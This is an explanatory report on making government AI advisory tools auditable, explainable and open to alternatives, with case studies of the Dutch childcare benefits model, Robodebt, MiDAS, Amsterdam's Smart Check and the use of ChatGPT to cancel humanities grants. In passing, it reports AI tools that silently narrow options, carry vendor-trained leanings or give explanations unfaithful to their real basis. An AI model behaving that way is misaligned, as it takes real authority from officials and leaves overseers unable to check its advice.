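# Designing AI advisory tools for government so that their advice can be audited, explained and kept open to alternatives

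## What an advisory tool does and what the three requirements mean

An AI advisory tool for government is an AI system whose output informs a public decision that an official formally takes. Benefit offices and child-welfare agencies use such tools to score cases. Ministries use them to summarise public comments, search old files and draft policy options. The official signs the decision and answers for the result, but the tool may have largely determined it before the official sees the file. The requirements that advice be auditable, explainable and non-exclusive are meant to address this problem. All three words are used loosely in ordinary language, so they need definitions strict enough that a tool can fail to meet them.

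Advice comes at two levels. Case-level advice concerns one person, household or firm, such as a risk score for a family or a suggested decision on a benefit claim. Policy-level advice concerns a rule, a budget or a programme. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) divide policymaking into collecting, interpreting and synthesising information, and drafting text, and they see a use for AI in all four. Errors in policy-level advice can be harder to notice. Someone who loses a benefit has a reason to complain and usually a route of appeal, but nobody is notified when a summary of public comments leaves out an objection.

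It also matters whether the tool predicts what will happen or recommends an action. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, treats predictions as inputs to a manager's thinking and recommendations as proposed actions that come with a rationale. Park argues that once such proposals become routine, decision support begins to work as delegated judgement.

### From the question to the review

In an invented case, a county transport department must decide what to do about Route 14, a rural bus line that loses passengers every year. An officer asks for advice from a tool that runs on a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models learn from text and answer written requests.

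When the officer asks how the county can cut the cost of Route 14, the question already frames the line as an expense. A colleague who asked how villagers will reach the hospital would probably get a different list of options. In case-level tools, designers build the framing into the software, so it happens earlier and is harder to see. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes how need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score, and opportunity becomes an eligibility threshold. A caseworker who receives only the score has little occasion to ask whether cost was a good stand-in for need.

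In *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, reports small tests that illustrate how much the wording of a request can affect a language model's answer. The testers had a model draft replies to two emails about AI regulation, one from the office of a centre-left German politician and one from the office of a centre-right politician. Both emails asked what the evidence most strongly supports. The reply to the centre-left office found strong regulation better supported, while the reply to the centre-right office favoured caution against sweeping regulation, both with medium confidence. The emails differed in more than the politician's name, because each also stated the office's worries, and AlgorithmWatch reports other cases in which the conclusion did not reverse. Still, an official who saw only one of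 the replies would have had no sign that its conclusion depended on who was asking.

Next, someone chooses the data and documents the tool will use. They connect it to the passenger counts and the bus operator's contract, but nobody adds the survey that a parish council ran last spring. If the tool searches an archive, its ranking of the results determines which papers enter the advice. If it uses a language model, the training data also limits the advice because, as Fourie and colleagues point out, what is missing from the training data is largely missing from the output. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compares this kind of control with the Tang court in imperial China, where the eunuchs who carried reports to the emperor gained the power to hurry some and delay others. They did not always need to falsify anything. The analogy is a useful warning to reviewers who check only whether each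 document is accurate, though it is not evidence about present-day offices.

When the tool then produces its scores or options, the provider (the body that develops or supplies it) influences them in a way that the deployer (the body that uses it) cannot easily see. Park tested language models on 20 business dilemmas, each with two defensible options. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the firm can either keep producing and monitor it or halt and find the source. In each dilemma, one option was closer to the values that vendors train into their models, such as safety and honesty. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, leaned towards that option in 10 of the 20 dilemmas before its developer's instruction and alignment training, and in 19 afterwards. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, two small commercial models from 2025, did so in all 20.

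Park then added pressure, such as an imminent bankruptcy, to the dilemmas in which a model had favoured the vendor's side. Llama switched its recommendation in 67% of these conditions before the extra training and in 9% after it. GPT switched in 25% and Claude in 2%. Park also derives how far a model's behaviour has to move before its recommendation flips. If the model picks its favourite with probability *p* under a neutral question, the minimum shift is −½ ln(4*p*(1−*p*)), in a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. This minimum is 0.51 for *p* = 0.90 and 1.61 for *p* = 0.99, so prompting may not be able to overturn a strong leaning. The deployer did not choose the leaning and may not know how far it extends, which is a problem even if the leaning is one that many public bodies would welcome, such as holding to food safety when money is short. These figures come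 from business dilemmas and may not carry over to government work.

Suppose the tool generates six options for Route 14 but shows only three, and the top one, a renewal of the present contract, comes with a finished memo. The option set, meaning all the courses of action that the tool puts before the official, has shrunk by half, and the renewal takes far less effort to adopt than the other two. Niu explains that depending on a polished draft becomes rational when approving it takes less effort than reconstructing the record behind it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. Park argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even if managers keep the formal sign-off.

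The official now decides, often in a hurry and subject to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and discount evidence against it. Someone then writes down the reasons for the decision. If the tool drafts these too, the text may list the merits of the renewal without mentioning the three options that the tool never showed the official. Someone who read the file later would assume that the county had considered all the options.

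That reader may be a judge or an auditor. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) draw on English administrative law to argue that a review has to cover the whole process, from the commissioning of the system to the effects of its use. Faults often lie outside the model, in the purpose it serves or in poor assumptions about its use. They also identify an obstacle to review, "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people involved do not think to record the relevant facts. A possible example comes from Germany, where the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with AI chatbots to structure his thoughts. When AlgorithmWatch requested his prompts under freedom-of-information rules, the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as minister.

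A lack of known errors is also weak evidence that an AI tool is reliable. Niu compares countries from 2016 to 2024 and finds that AI failures were less visible in public records where state capacity and digitalisation were higher. These states may make fewer mistakes, or they may handle mistakes internally before anyone outside hears of them. Incident counts alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

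### Rules, statistical models and language models

Different kinds of tools let reviewers inspect different things. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems by what they allow officials, auditors and citizens to do.

In a rule-based system, people write the decision rules directly in code. Florida's ACCESS and Texas's TIERS, two platforms that determine eligibility for public benefits, work this way. An outsider with the code can in principle trace any result to a rule. The result may still be unlawful. Failures in these systems typically arose because the code misstated a rule or distorted the policy. When thousands of rules intersect, they can also be too complex for a person to follow.

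A statistical model derives its rules from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect. It uses logistic regression, a method that gives each variable a weight and combines the weighted values into a probability. Auditors can read the weights to see which variables push a score up, but they must still check whether the old records reflect past inequalities. More complex statistical models can't be read this way, so auditors must infer how they work from their behaviour.

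Redbox, a chatbot for British civil servants, used a large language model to summarise documents and answer research questions. It had over 6,000 users in the summer of 2025, according to AlgorithmWatch. By October the government was winding it down, partly because commercial products such as Microsoft Copilot had become available. An outside company usually trains the model in tools like this, so the deployer cannot inspect the training data or process. The same request can produce different answers, because the model picks each fragment of text at random, weighted by probability. An official can ask the model to explain an answer and will get a fluent reply, but Rystrøm and colleagues warn that the explanation may not reflect the actual basis of the answer.

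Many products mix these kinds. For example, a statistical model may compute a score and a language model may write the paragraph that justifies it, so a reviewer has to check the score and the paragraph separately. Agentic systems, which carry out sequences of actions through other software, may also have no single moment of advice to examine.

### What an outsider must be able to do

The table defines each requirement by what it allows an outsider to do. An outsider is someone who took no part in the decision. "Non-exclusive" has two senses, so it has two rows.

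| Requirement | If the tool meets it, an outsider can | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Auditable | reconstruct from stored records what the official asked, what the tool returned and what the official did with it | The office kept the final memo but neither the request nor the discarded options |
| Explainable | learn what produced the output, and check that account against the tool | The explanation names income, but no change in income ever alters the score |
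| Non-exclusive as a basis | find a ground for the decision besides the tool's output, and confirm that the official could depart from it | The software offers no way to refuse a recommendation |
| Non-exclusive in its options | compare the option set with an independent list, and find no serious alternative missing and no undisclosed tilt towards the default option | The tool drops a workable alternative and gives no reason |

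The stored records form the audit trail, but Cobbe and colleagues note that too much information, or the wrong kind, can make a process opaque. A large log would fail the requirement if nobody could connect its entries to a particular decision.

Explainability requires a faithful explanation, which names what actually produced the output, rather than a plausible story that the tool or the official supplies afterwards. An argument for renewing the Route 14 contract may be sound policy analysis and still not explain why the tool ranked renewal first.

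The first sense of non-exclusive comes from Italian administrative courts. In *Italy*, Galetta and D'Ancona (2026) trace how it entered legislation such as the Public Contracts Code, which requires a human contribution "capable of controlling, validating or refuting the automated decision". This sense protects the official's power to override the tool's recommendation, but it does not cover alternatives the official never saw.

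The second sense fills that gap. The default option is the action that follows if nobody objects, usually current policy or the institution's usual choice. The independent list in the table is a reference set of serious options or views that people have drawn up without the tool. A list of options can narrow people's thinking even when it looks complete. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) works through an invented tool for public investment and concludes that participants must be able to question its framing, reject every option and add their own. This is a design argument without experimental results, but the point also holds for advice on individual cases. A risk score alone contains no options, but the procedure around it may let the caseworker choose only "investigate" or "close", when a home visit or an offer of help would also have been possible.

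AI may also widen a choice. Searching for alternatives takes a lot of resources, and Park lists help with that search as one reason organisations adopt these tools. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that AI systems could set out the trade-offs, winners and losers of different policies for democratic institutions to evaluate, provided the framing informs deliberation and does not manipulate it.

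### Why the requirements are separate

Suppose the county in the Route 14 example buys a better tool that stores every request, document and draft. Its explanation is faithful. The passenger counts and contract price are listed as the reasons for the result, and when an auditor changes those figures, the recommendation changes as expected from the explanation. The officer has time to think, has independent evidence from the depot and may refuse the advice. But the tool returns only one option, which is to renew the present contract with fewer buses. It leaves out an on-request bus, a service shared with the neighbouring county and a taxi subsidy.

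This tool is auditable and explainable, and the officer need not base the decision on its advice alone, but it leaves out other options. Better logs would record that omission in more detail without correcting it. The officer can refuse the advice, but that means more work, because the tool offers no alternative to start from. Another tool could equally list all four options fairly but keep no record, or attach an invented rationale to each. A buyer therefore has to test for each requirement separately, because a pass on one is no evidence about the others.

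### Why a default may deserve some weight

The renewal might still be the right decision. Passengers have arranged jobs and school places around the current timetable. The operator and the county know what the contract requires of them, while a new arrangement may lead to legal disputes. Change also takes money and staff time, sometimes more than it saves. In case-level work, following the usual practice also means that similar people receive similar treatment.

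Current policy may also have an authority that a newly generated option lacks, because an elected body approved the policy. Zhu and colleagues make the related point that operations need reasonably stable goals, authorised by someone with the power to do so. In their design, participants can compare a plan that maximises energy output with one that protects land, but the operating plan changes only after the responsible body approves a revision.

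A tool may therefore give the default some weight, as long as it discloses this. Suppose the Route 14 advice stated that a switch would cost a certain sum and take eighteen months, and that the ranking counts both. A councillor could then dispute the sum or decide that the delay is worth it. The councillor could not do so if the tool favoured the default without saying so, through the order of the list or by requiring evidence only for the new options.

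An advisory tool can also have an undisclosed bias away from current policy. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok allocate social budgets for Spain and Germany, and all four distorted the structure of the existing welfare budgets in the same way. Because the pattern recurred across models and countries, the paper infers that it comes from training data that mirror public debate, where housing and youth unemployment feature far more than contributory pensions and structural health spending. A check only for bias towards the status quo would miss this distortion.

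## Failures of systems that advised on benefits and fraud

Four systems for benefits and fraud control show what can go wrong when a public body acts on a machine's output. The Dutch childcare benefits model and Amsterdam's Smart Check selected applications for an official to examine. Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan went beyond advice for part of the time they were in use, producing debts or fraud findings with little or no human checking. All four used fixed rules or statistical models. Language models have since failed in other ways, for example when US officials used ChatGPT in deciding which grants to terminate.

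### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state reimburses part of what parents pay for childcare, from a third of the cost for families with high incomes to 96% for those with low incomes. It pays in advance and settles the exact amount later, so a family can end up owing money. The tax authority runs the scheme, and from 2011 it focused increasingly on fraud. Political pressure grew after a criminal group claimed benefits in the names of people it had brought from Bulgaria.

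In 2013 the Dutch tax authority began to use a risk classification model. The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated the model and published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*. The model learned from past applications that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. Training produced a scorecard with points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the childcare centre. Each month the model gave every application a risk score between 0 and 1, and staff manually reviewed the 100 with the highest scores. In another statement, the tax authority said that staff in principle reviewed all applications scoring above 0.8 and then added those with the next highest scores.

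The reviewer could read the application and contact the parent, but could not see which indicators had produced the score. A high score could delay the payment and lead to a request for documents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), reviewers could also label an applicant a fraudster, however small the error. A reviewer who does not know why a file was selected cannot discount a bad reason for selecting it, and may treat the selection itself as a sign of guilt.

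One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The director of the benefits division told the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, that not having it raised the risk score but could not produce a high score without other indicators. Entitlement depends partly on lawful residence, yet the model had no indicator for that. The regulator concluded that the tax authority could have used less intrusive data and that the citizenship indicator was discriminatory.

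The regulator found that the model ignored second nationalities and counted dual nationals as Dutch, though press accounts often describe the role of nationality differently. NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020) reported that the tax authority still had over 1.4 million people on file as dual nationals in May 2018, and that this affected their chances of getting the allowance. The regulator also found it unlawful to keep those records. Staff used nationality separately from the model, in manual searches for organised fraud. Amnesty International recounts that after an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. An auditor who looked only at the model would have missed these searches.

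Poor records made the investigation harder. In July 2017 the tax authority told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. The director withdrew that statement in April 2019. The tax authority says it used the citizenship indicator from 2013, but nobody documented the model's training before March 2016, so the regulator could confirm the indicator's use only from then until October 2018. By then the indicator no longer helped to predict errors, and the tax authority removed it. An employee had also deleted the nationality searches, citing data protection rules, so the regulator could not determine how often staff had run them. The regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*.

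Amnesty International acknowledges that the model was only one part of the scandal. The repayment rules caused much of the harm. The tax authority could reclaim all the benefits a family had received because of a missing signature or a late contribution to childcare costs. If it had labelled parents as fraudsters and they owed more than €3,000, it assumed intent or gross negligence without checking and refused to let them pay in instalments. It had to recover enough money to cover the cost of its fraud detection, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Parents who asked what was wrong with their papers often got no answer.

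Poorer families had more to lose because they had received larger benefits. They also had higher risk scores. DutchReview's *Dutch tax authorities specifically targeted low-income individuals for fraud* cites findings by the broadcaster RTL that 82.3% of the 1,000 highest scores belonged to households with incomes under €20,000.

Four government advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the Dutch benefits system could push people into serious debt. The childcare benefit scandal became public only in 2018, when RTL reported on it. A parliamentary committee called the treatment of parents an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the next month. A second parliamentary inquiry concluded that the same thing could happen again unless officials changed how they regard people's constitutional rights (DutchNews, *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined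 lives*, 2024).

The government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused. It had recognised 33,335 victims by January 2024 (DutchNews, 2024) and almost 38,000 by that October (NL Times' *benefits scandal* coverage). These totals are an uncertain measure of how many people the tax authority harmed. In June 2026 the newspaper *NRC*, citing seven sources and internal documents, reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation without being real victims (NL Times, *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say*, 2026). Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) adds that senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings about this, that real victims waited longer as a result, and that the ministry will not reclaim the money.

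Many families are still waiting for further damages. In September 2026, one foundation that handles these claims was completing about 300 a month and needed to reach 675 a month to meet the government's target for the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). The state's liability may also grow. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent, according to Blik op nieuws' *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*. Eight days later, three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026).

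### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, looked for welfare overpayments going back to the financial year 2010–11. The government had annual income figures from the tax office, but it paid benefits fortnightly, based on what a person had earned in that fortnight. The scheme divided the annual income evenly across the year and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

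A simplified example shows how this creates a false debt. Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar the recipient earns above A$150 in that fortnight. Someone claims it for 13 fortnights while out of work, then stops claiming and works for the remaining 13 fortnights of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight. They earn A$26,000 over the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight.

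| | 13 fortnights on benefit | 13 fortnights in work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$2,000 |
| Earnings assumed after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on actual earnings | A$500 | None |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | A$75 | None claimed |

On the averaged figures, the person was entitled to 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75 in each fortnight on benefit. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$425 a fortnight, or A$5,525 over 13 fortnights, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing.

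Averaging can also understate a real debt. If someone earned an undeclared A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights they were on benefit and nothing for the rest of the year, they would owe A$5,525. Averaging would put their income at A$500 a fortnight and their debt at A$2,275. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings, and many people on unemployment benefits have irregular earnings.

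An official could not tell from the annual total when the person had earned the money. The person could prove the dates with payslips, but was asked for them years later, when the employer might have closed or the payslips might be gone. The summary of the official inquiry, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, states that averaging, as the scheme used it, produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law.

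Parts of the government knew about the legal problem before the scheme started. The Department of Human Services set out the plan in June 2014 in a minute that identified no legal obstacle. The Department of Social Services sought its own legal advice and learned in November 2014 that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time, according to LSJ, a journal for Australian lawyers.

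Later warnings did not stop the scheme either. It faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, and numerous tribunal decisions rejected the use of averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The acting Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated but left concerns about legality out of the 2017 report. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious* reports that the Royal Commission found this omission gave the scheme a "veneer of legitimacy". Neilson's *'Compromised' in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* (2023) states that the legal team at the Department of Social Services sought advice to justify averaging in September 2017. The government did not announce until November 2019 that it would stop raising debts solely on the basis of averaged income,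 according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024).

Robodebt affected more than 400,000 people. In 2020 the government promised to refund A$721 million on about 470,000 debts, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation. The Royal Commission heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

Commissioner Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. The preface to her report, published in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how little interest there was in whether the scheme was legal, and refers to "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal its lack of a legal basis. The National Anti-Corruption Commission then investigated the conduct of six people referred to it over the scheme. It held no public hearings and published its report in March 2026 (NACC, 2026).

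### Michigan's MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, determined whether people qualified for unemployment benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. From October 2013 to August 2015, it made fraud findings without human backup, in cases that went back as far as 2007. It falsely accused about 20,000 people during that time, as the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency acknowledged in an account that GovTech published. Some faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars.

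Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that Michigan's automated unemployment system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and that 93% of those the state had reviewed were wrong. The state auditor found a similar error rate among appeals, where only 8% of the fraud findings held up, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Neither figure applies to all 53,633 cases, because the state had reviewed only some of them and people who appeal are not a random sample.

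The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 further findings in which employees had played some part. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave interim results in May 2017. Of 14,454 cases reviewed, the agency had upheld 7,582 and reversed 6,872, or 47.5%. This rate is much lower than 93%, but the two groups contained different cases, so the gap does not show how many errors the employees caught. The 47.5% is still the more worrying figure for anyone who expects an official's involvement to make a system safe.

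In 72% of these reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter, much as Robodebt averaged income over a year. Suppose a worker earned $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaging makes it look as if the worker earned $600 in each of the 13 weeks, which contradicts the claim's report of no wages in the last seven. An employee who checks the claim against that average will find the same false contradiction that the software flagged. The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice, and the agency began to reverse such findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown.

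In an audit released in April 2016, the state auditor found that the agency had failed in 2014 to give proper notice to people accused of fraud, which left many unable to appeal before the deadline. The auditor also said that the agency had to explain better why it was accusing someone, as FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports.

The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later it had completed its review of fraud cases and was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Claimants sued for damages in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that they could seek money from the state for violations of their constitutional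 right to due process, and the state settled for $20 million that year. The agency kept the technology after it ended the automatic findings, and in December 2023 it was still planning to replace its "antiquated" system, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either resolved or addressed* (2023).

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

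Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Its Smart Check model estimated which welfare applications deserved further investigation, a judgment staff had previously made themselves. The city wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find errors in a larger share of the applications it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. When journalists asked for the code and documents in January 2023, the city supplied them immediately. The journalists' analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, is the most detailed account of what happened.

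The model used 15 features, none of which explicitly recorded gender or racial background. It was an Explainable Boosting Machine, a statistical model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so a reader can see what raised a score. The model could not reject anyone, but applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home.

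The city had trained the model on its own past investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation worthy" was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, whereas staff using the old manual process had flagged only about 7% of the people on welfare. Explaining an individual score would not have revealed either problem.

The bias tests required the city to decide what fairness meant. The figures for its original model show why this was difficult:

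| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Share of applicants needing no investigation whom the model flagged | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Dutch applicants fared worse on the second measure, and non-Dutch applicants fared worse on the other three. The third measure is the product of the first two. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were more often correct, but the model flagged them so much more often that they were still more likely to face a needless investigation. If the true share of problem applications differs between groups, reducing the gap on one of these measures will increase it on another.

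The city chose the third measure to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly. It tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, it gave more weight to those of Western nationals and less to those of non-Western nationals. It did the reverse among the other cases. The gap between the two groups nearly disappeared. But the gap widened for full-time parents, who were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged.

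The city also consulted the Participatieraad, a council representing the people the project would affect most. Its members raised concerns about bias and personal data and named specific variables that could lead to discrimination. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the developers made changes in response before the pilot began.

From June to August 2023 the model screened all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found a problem barely changed from the old process. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, since problem applications were much rarer in real life than in the training data. A higher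 threshold could have reduced the number of investigations, but the low threshold does not obviously explain the reversed bias, and raising it might not have corrected it. Because the model had replaced the manual process, the city could not compare the two on the same applications.

In late November 2023 the city announced that it was shelving Smart Check. Lighthouse reports that the city stopped because the pilot had failed on bias and performance. On its page, the city describes the results as positive on the chosen measures and attributes the decision to the city council, whose concerns resembled those of the Participatieraad. Lighthouse's account is the stronger evidence on how the model performed because it includes figures, though the city ran the tests for the journalists and could not fully reproduce its own earlier results. The council could still have objected to the project in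 principle, regardless of the results.

### Which safeguards would have exposed the causes

Four causes account for most of the harm in the Netherlands, Australia and Michigan. The table compares how far a log, a faithful explanation and a wider set of options could have addressed each cause.

| Cause | Log | Faithful explanation | Wider option set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | Exposes it only if someone checks the records against the law | Exposes it to anyone who knows the real earnings | Helps if it includes asking for weekly or fortnightly figures |
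| Hidden reason for selection | Exposes it to auditors if it includes each version of the model | Exposes it to the reviewer and the applicant | Does not expose it |
| Ignored objections | Shows who received a warning and when | Does not expose them | Helps if stopping the scheme is one of the options |
| Burden of proof moved to the citizen | Does not expose it unless it records who had to supply the evidence | Helps the citizen to respond but leaves the burden in place | Helps if the agency can first gather evidence itself |

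An honest explanation would have helped most against income averaging. If the government had stated in a debt notice that it assumed earnings of A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, the person in the example would have spotted the mistake at once. A log alone might have shown nothing unusual, because the software applied the same wrong rule every time. But Australian officials would not have learned anything new about the law from an explanation, since one department had already received advice that averaging did not comply with it.

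Dutch reviewers could not see why an applicant had been selected, and this is the clearest case for combining two safeguards. A list of indicators beside each score would have shown them that citizenship had counted against an applicant. The regulator would still have needed the old scorecards and training records to find out when that practice began. Neither safeguard would have covered the manual searches by nationality unless logging extended beyond the model.

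Software cannot make an organisation act on an objection. A log linking the 2014 legal advice to the Robodebt proposal would have made it harder for officials to claim later that they had not known, and a set of options that included changing the law or dropping the scheme would have presented that choice to ministers. But the officials who controlled the file could still have left the advice out. The record of objections therefore needs to reach someone outside the department who has the power to stop the scheme.

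A tool could meet all the requirements for good advice while the agency using it still demands old payslips from people who have done nothing wrong, because the agency's procedures determine who bears the burden of proof. The remedy is a rule that the agency must find evidence for a debt before it sends the bill.

Smart Check had a different weakness. Its behaviour changed when it was used on new applications, although its method was explainable and its designers had taken advice and tested it for bias. The city discovered the change by recording the results of investigations and breaking them down by group. An explanation of any single score could not have revealed it. The city also had to be willing to abandon a project its staff had spent years on.

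## Failures of generative AI in grants, rulemaking and policy reports

Dutch reviewers received a risk score with no reasons, but officials who use a large language model have the opposite problem, because it will give them a fluent reason for almost any conclusion they ask about. The best-documented example is the 2025 termination of US humanities grants, where a lawsuit forced the government to hand over the prompt, the answers and the emails. Much less is public about US plans to draft regulations with AI, and most of it comes from internal slides and press reports of what officials said in private.

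### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the Trump administration terminated more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that awards competitive grants to scholars, writers and institutions. In January President Trump had ordered an end to government programmes for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), a term with no fixed definition. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, took over choosing which grants to terminate. Its two main members on the project were Justin Fox and Nathan Cavanaugh.

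Fox classed as DEI all the grants that NEH staff had marked as at risk of promoting DEI or "gender ideology". He also built a "Detection List" of keywords such as "gay", "tribal", "melting pot" and "equality", and sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". The American Council of Learned Societies, one of the plaintiffs, has published the court exhibits that contain these details (ACLS, 2026). DOGE did not run similar searches for "white", "Caucasian" or "heterosexual", according to the Constitutional Accountability Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*.

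Fox also gave ChatGPT the descriptions of 1,162 grants, each with the same prompt: "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to begin with yes or no and add a brief explanation, in less than 120 characters total. Fox told it to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". The answers went into a spreadsheet.

The wording made a yes likely, because any connection to DEI was enough, however slight. The prompt did not distinguish a project that studies a minority from one that promotes a hiring policy. ChatGPT saw only a short description of each project, not the application. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it, according to the Authors Guild (2026), the writers' association that brought the second lawsuit. The projects ChatGPT labelled as DEI included studies of ancient Jewish texts, the persecution of Uyghurs in China and American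 women in Paris in the early 1900s. A yes for the Uyghur study is a defensible answer to Fox's question, but it is not a useful reason to cancel the grant. ChatGPT also answered yes for a study of the plastics industry, which is hard to defend on any reading of the question.

ChatGPT's answers cannot explain all the terminations. The Associated Press reported that DOGE cancelled more grants than Fox had submitted to ChatGPT, and that only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden survived (Collins, 2026, *Judge finds Trump's DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*). For many grants, a "no" from ChatGPT would probably not have changed the outcome. ChatGPT may mainly have supplied reasons for decisions that DOGE was going to make anyway.

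An official with relevant knowledge noticed the errors, so this is not a plain case of automation bias. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, read the reasons and told DOGE that many of them "mischaracterized" the grants. He and his assistant chair, Adam Wolfson, drew up a spreadsheet of grants to keep. DOGE overruled him. McDonald had the power to stop the process but did not use it, and wrote to DOGE's staff that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects".

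The recipients learned none of this. The termination letters carried McDonald's signature, although DOGE had drafted and sent them. One said that the NEH was redirecting its funds "in furtherance of the President's agenda", and did not mention ChatGPT or the reason in the spreadsheet. The agency's chief information officer wrote to one group of grantees that NEH staff had not realised it was happening.

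Obtaining the rest took a long court fight. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* recounts that the government first produced only 23 documents originating from the NEH. In December 2025 the judge, Colleen McMahon, found this record incomplete. It lacked email attachments and the review's central tool, a shared spreadsheet that staff at several agencies had edited. She ordered the government to produce DOGE's material as well and to let the plaintiffs question officials under oath. In January 2026 the government handed over about 3,700 documents but withheld 96 until she ordered their release. Cavanaugh, Fox, Wolfson and McDonald gave depositions in the last days of that month, nine months after the grants had ended.

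### What the court decided and what it said about ChatGPT

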